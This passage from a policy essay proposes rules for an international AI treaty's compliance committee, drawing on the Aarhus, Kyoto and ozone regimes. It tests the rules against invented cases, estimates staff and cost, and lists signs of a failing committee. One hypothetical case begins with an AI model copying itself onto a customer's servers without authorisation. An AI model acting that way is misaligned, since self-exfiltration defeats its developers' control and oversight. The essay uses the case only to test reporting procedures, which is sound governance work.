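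6. The committee may request specific records, hold hearings, interview the regulator's staff in private and send two reviewers to read its files. It has no right to enter data centres or examine models. The visits come from Kyoto. If a Party refuses one, the committee may record that it could not check the Party's report, but may not assume that the Party is hiding something else.

7. In a case about a late or missing document, the Party has three weeks to reply, and the committee publishes its findings within ten weeks of opening the case. In any other case the Party has six weeks. The file check and hearing follow by week 14, draft findings by week 18, comments by week 21 and final findings by week 24. The idea of a fast and an ordinary timetable comes from Kyoto. An open case continues even if the Party leaves the treaty, a point on which Kyoto was unclear.

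8. Trade secrets go into a sealed file. Two experts, whom the Party chooses from a list that all the Parties have approved, read classified material and answer the committee's questions about it. The identities of complainants, and of anyone else whom exposure could endanger, stay hidden from every Party. Aarhus protects complainants' names in this way but has no comparable procedure for military secrets.

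9. Findings of fact take effect after 26 weeks unless three quarters of the Parties vote in writing to reject them. A new interpretation of the treaty needs the approval of three quarters of those voting at the next Meeting of the Parties. The idea of findings that stand by default comes from the World Trade Organization.

10. The committee starts with advice and practical help. It can then require a plan within 13 weeks, followed by progress reports. Once its findings are in force, it can issue a caution with a date attached, and suspend recognition of the Party's safety approvals if nothing has changed by then. The combination of help and pressure comes from the ozone treaty and the suspension from Kyoto. The dated caution comes from Aarhus. A draft decision on Bulgaria, reproduced by the Council of the EU, set a caution for 1 January 2028 unless Bulgaria improved public participation in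 land-use planning by the previous October.

11. Each Party's law must protect employees, contractors and evaluators who contact the committee. A rapporteur writes to the government within a week of hearing about retaliation. The Aarhus Parties created such a post 19 years after they opened their complaints procedure. Under this rule, the Parties must fill and fund it before the committee accepts its first complaint.

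12. The Parties agree on a four-year budget with fixed shares, none above 20 per cent, and the budget includes pay for members. A Party two years in arrears loses its vote, as in the UN General Assembly. Aarhus relies on voluntary contributions and unpaid members.

### Alternatives to these rules

Public access is probably the hardest of these rules to negotiate. The 2006 draft for the pollution protocol listed four versions of this rule. The public could complain only about Parties that had agreed to such complaints, about all Parties except those that had opted out permanently, about all except those that had opted out for up to four years, or about every Party. A designer who needed the United States or China to join could reasonably accept a four-year opt-out.

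The same UNECE draft contained another option, based on a treaty about cross-border environmental assessments. The public could send information to the committee, which would decide whether to act on it. This would protect the committee from mass complaints, but it would also let its members avoid cases that might annoy a powerful government.

Landmark Chambers' *The Compliance Committee and the exhaustion of domestic remedies* argues that the overworked Aarhus committee must become more selective about the complaints it admits. An AI committee could go further and take only cases involving the largest developers. It would work faster but might miss a series of minor failures that showed a regulator was inattentive. Hearing the most serious cases first would miss less, although minor complaints could wait for years.

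Designers may also disagree about who should nominate members. The 2006 draft included versions that let environmental organisations nominate candidates, but the 2007 draft left nominations to governments, which were to consider outside suggestions. The second approach may suit AI better, since many research organisations with relevant experts receive money from developers or hope to work with them.

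Major states might also refuse to join if a Party can be suspended without a vote. Drafters could let the Meeting of the Parties decide on suspensions and limit the committee to issuing findings and cautions. A large bloc could then protect its members from suspension, but the findings would still be public.

### A late incident report

The three countries in these cases and all details about them are invented. In the first case, a developer in Arland finds that one of its models has copied itself to a customer's servers. The developer reports this to the regulator on 4 March 2030. The regulator must pass the report to the treaty's secretariat by 18 March but does so on 27 May, ten weeks late.

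The secretariat cannot notice the delay until the report arrives because it does not know about the incident. The report's dates then show that it is late, and the secretariat opens a case on 3 June without anyone having to accuse Arland.

Arland replies on 24 June and encloses the regulator's log and emails. These show that officials began to investigate within two days, but the regulator's lawyers held back the report while they asked the company about trade secrets. Arland argues that the case is now pointless because the report has arrived. It adds that the government does not control the regulator, which is independent by law.

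Neither argument succeeds. The Aarhus committee has held that a state is responsible for the acts of all its organs, including local authorities and courts, as Schneider and Andrusevych record in their summary of a British case. It has also found breaches that had already ended. Moldova missed the deadlines for two national reports, and the committee found a breach for both, although Moldova had submitted one of them by then. The committee later confirmed that Moldova was reporting properly again, according to draft decisions in the Council of the EU paper.

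On 12 August the committee finds that Arland missed the deadline by ten weeks and that the breach ended on 27 May. It advises the regulator to send future reports at once, with sensitive passages blacked out. The Parties do not reject the findings, which take effect on 10 February 2031. By then, Arland's next half-yearly report shows that the regulator has passed on four more incident reports on time. The committee closes the case on 10 March, 40 weeks after it began.

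This worked because the regulator eventually sent the report. If it had not, the committee would have had to wait for an employee, a victim or a journalist to come forward. Drafters could close this gap by requiring developers to send the secretariat a receipt, containing only a date and a reference number, each time they report a serious incident to their regulator. The secretariat would then have known on 19 March that Arland's report was overdue.

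### A regulator that does not use its powers

Belmar has an excellent AI law. Its regulator can demand documents, inspect companies and halt training runs, but it has done none of these in two years. It has six employees, two with technical training. On 9 September 2030, an engineer at the country's largest developer complains to the committee. She says that the company left a failed test out of a safety report and that the regulator never asks about such reports. She gives the date and title of the test but none of the data.

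She does not have to wait 13 weeks for the regulator's answer, because the regulator is the subject of her complaint. The committee notifies Belmar by letter on 7 October. To protect her, the committee asks for every safety report from the past year, with the regulator's decision on each, and does not mention the failed test. In November the company's lawyers start questioning her team anyway. She contacts the rapporteur, who writes to the government within a week asking it to stop any retaliation.

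Belmar answers on 18 November that the treaty sets no minimum number of staff. It says the regulator has imposed no penalties because it has found no breaches, and that employees and the public can report anything the regulator misses. The Aarhus committee rejected a similar argument in a case about Ireland's renewable energy plan. Schneider and Andrusevych explain that the EU was supposed to monitor whether Ireland gave the public a proper say in the plan, and could not do this by relying on complaints.

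In December two reviewers spend three days at the regulator's office. They find 11 safety reports but no written decision on any of them, and no record that anyone asked a company any questions. In private interviews, two officials admit that they only check whether pages are missing. At the committee's request, the regulator asks the developer for the complete test logs behind all its reports. The developer refuses, citing trade secrets, and the regulator does not pursue the matter.

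The committee holds a hearing on 13 January 2031 and publishes its findings on 24 March. All nine members agree that Belmar broke the duty to issue a written decision on every safety test. Seven also conclude that a regulator must have enough qualified staff to understand the reports it receives, while the other two object that the treaty does not say so. The committee makes no finding about the failed test because its only evidence is the engineer's account.

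Belmar urges other governments to reject the findings, but far fewer than three quarters agree. The finding about the missing decisions takes effect on 22 September 2031, 54 weeks after the complaint. The conclusion about staff is a new interpretation, so it needs approval at the next Meeting of the Parties and may not get it.

Other governments can use the first finding whatever happens to the second. They now know that Belmar's approvals have no recorded assessment behind them, and can ask its developers for more evidence. The committee warns Belmar that it will suspend recognition of the approvals on 1 October 2032 unless the regulator has started to issue reasoned decisions. Belmar could respond by having the same six people sign a standard letter for each report, so reviewers would have to read a sample of the decisions and ask the officials to explain them.

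The case would end uncertainly, but it would still be quick by existing standards. Friends of the Earth filed its complaint about Britain's EU Withdrawal Bill in October 2017, according to Landmark Chambers' *Ongoing communications against the UK*, and waited eight years for the Aarhus committee's findings.

### A secret training run at a military site

From 3 February to 26 May 2031, the army of Corvia trains a powerful model at an air base without registering the run. About 300 people know about it. The chips come from a Corvian factory, so no foreign exporter has a record of them. Corvia's half-yearly report arrives on time, on 31 July, and accurately describes every civilian developer. Nobody complains, because anyone who did could go to prison. The committee has no reason to open a case, and Corvia gets a clean file.

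That is the most likely outcome, and shorter deadlines or more staff would not change it. The committee might learn something if outsiders happened to find evidence. Suppose that on 3 November 2031 a researcher publishes satellite images of new cooling equipment at the base. The register lists no data centre there, so the secretariat opens a case on 1 December. Corvia replies on 12 January 2032 that the building contains computers for weather forecasting and that its records are classified.

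Corvia then chooses two experts from the approved list and shows them a set of files. They see electricity bills and forecasting software but nothing about a training run, because the officials who concealed the run also selected the files. On 17 May 2032, almost a year after the run ended, the committee can at most find that Corvia failed to register a large data centre, and only if the treaty does not exempt military sites.

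An insider could still expose the run later. If a technician left Corvia in 2033 with purchase orders and a training schedule, the committee could probably establish the breach by 2034. The Parties could then suspend Corvia's safety approvals and treat its future reports with suspicion. But by then the army would have had the model for about three years, and Corvia's civilian developers would bear most of the penalty.

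### Workload and cost

The records of existing committees give a rough idea of how much work these rules would create. Under the Paris Agreement, about 120 Parties had to file transparency reports by the end of 2024, and three months later 37 of them, or 31 per cent, still had something missing, according to the UNFCCC. At that rate, if the AI treaty had 40 Parties that each filed two reports a year, its committee would open about 25 cases a year over missing reports.

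Such cases need not take long. The Paris committee opened 208 of them at a single four-day meeting, although UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) calls this an unprecedented caseload. Complaints take much more work. The table estimates a year's staff time from assumed numbers of complaints and hours per task.

| Task | Number a year | Hours each | Total hours |
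|---|---|---|---|
| Checking half-yearly reports | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Cases about missing reports | 25 | 15 | 375 |
| First reading of complaints | 300 | ⅓ | 100 |
| Closer examination of complaints | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Full cases with a file check and hearing | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Total | | | 6,275 |

At 1,600 hours per person, this is work for about four people. Two more could handle administration and check whether governments had carried out earlier recommendations. The Aarhus committee has produced four or five findings a year with two full-time staff. At that rate, six people could support about 13, so ten full cases a year seems feasible. A first reading of 5,000 machine-written complaints would add about a year of work for one person.

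Pay for the six staff and nine members would cost $1.74 million a year, including $200,000 for each staff member. File checks might add $250,000, the rapporteur's office $350,000, and hearings, travel and translation $300,000. That comes to $2.64 million. The Aarhus programme adds 13 per cent for administrative support, and doing the same here would raise the total to almost $3 million. These salaries would attract lawyers and auditors but few engineers from frontier developers, so the committee would have to borrow technical experts for some cases.

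Aarhus's own procedure is much cheaper. UNECE's *Decision II/7 Work Programme for 2006-2008* (2005) set aside $338,000 a year for compliance, enough for 1.4 staff, meetings and other expenses. The essential part, $252,000, was about 30 per cent of the convention's core costs before administrative support. The Council of the EU's *Draft EU+MS position paper* (2025) puts the whole convention's core work at $2.13 million a year from 2026 to 2029. If compliance still takes 30 per cent, it costs about $630,000 a year. The AI committee would cost nearly five times as much, mainly because it would have more staff and pay its members.

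A few countries would probably provide much of this money. Germany, Britain and France would have paid 47 per cent between them under the contributions that the Aarhus Parties declined to recommend. Approving a budget also does not guarantee that the money will arrive. The convention's current work programme includes two posts for experienced officials, but EEB reports that posts at this level have been vacant for years because of the funding crisis.

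### Warning signs in any committee

The table lists signs that a committee is failing. Readers can check some of them against a draft treaty before the committee exists, while others appear only after the committee has worked for a few years.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| No case has ever opened | Only governments can start one, or the duties are too vague to break | Who else can open a case, and which document would be missing after a breach |
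| Only small states are named | Powerful states escape scrutiny or are better at paperwork | Whether the committee has examined known incidents in the leading AI states |
| Findings are never endorsed | Governments can postpone the vote or block it | What happens to a finding if nobody votes |
| Reports are complete but uninformative | Ministries have learned to fill in the form | The regulator's file behind one entry, chosen at random |
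| Open states have many findings and closed states have none | People in closed states are afraid to complain | How many cases began without a complainant |
| Cases take longer than the life of a model | The committee has too few staff, or governments have too long to reply | The typical time from complaint to findings |
| Complaints suddenly stop | Employers or governments have punished earlier complainants | What happened to the last ten people who complained |

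Some of these signs have innocent explanations. A new committee may have no cases because the first reports are not due yet, and small states may really be late more often because they have fewer officials. Comparing the cases with what journalists, courts and researchers have found in the same countries is therefore more informative than counting them.

The draft rules should avoid the first and third problems, because missed deadlines open cases automatically and findings of fact take effect without a vote. But they would handle the difference between open and closed states badly. By the end of 2031 the committee would have findings against Arland, which sent a report late, and Belmar, which neglected its regulator, but none against Corvia, whose breach was by far the most serious.
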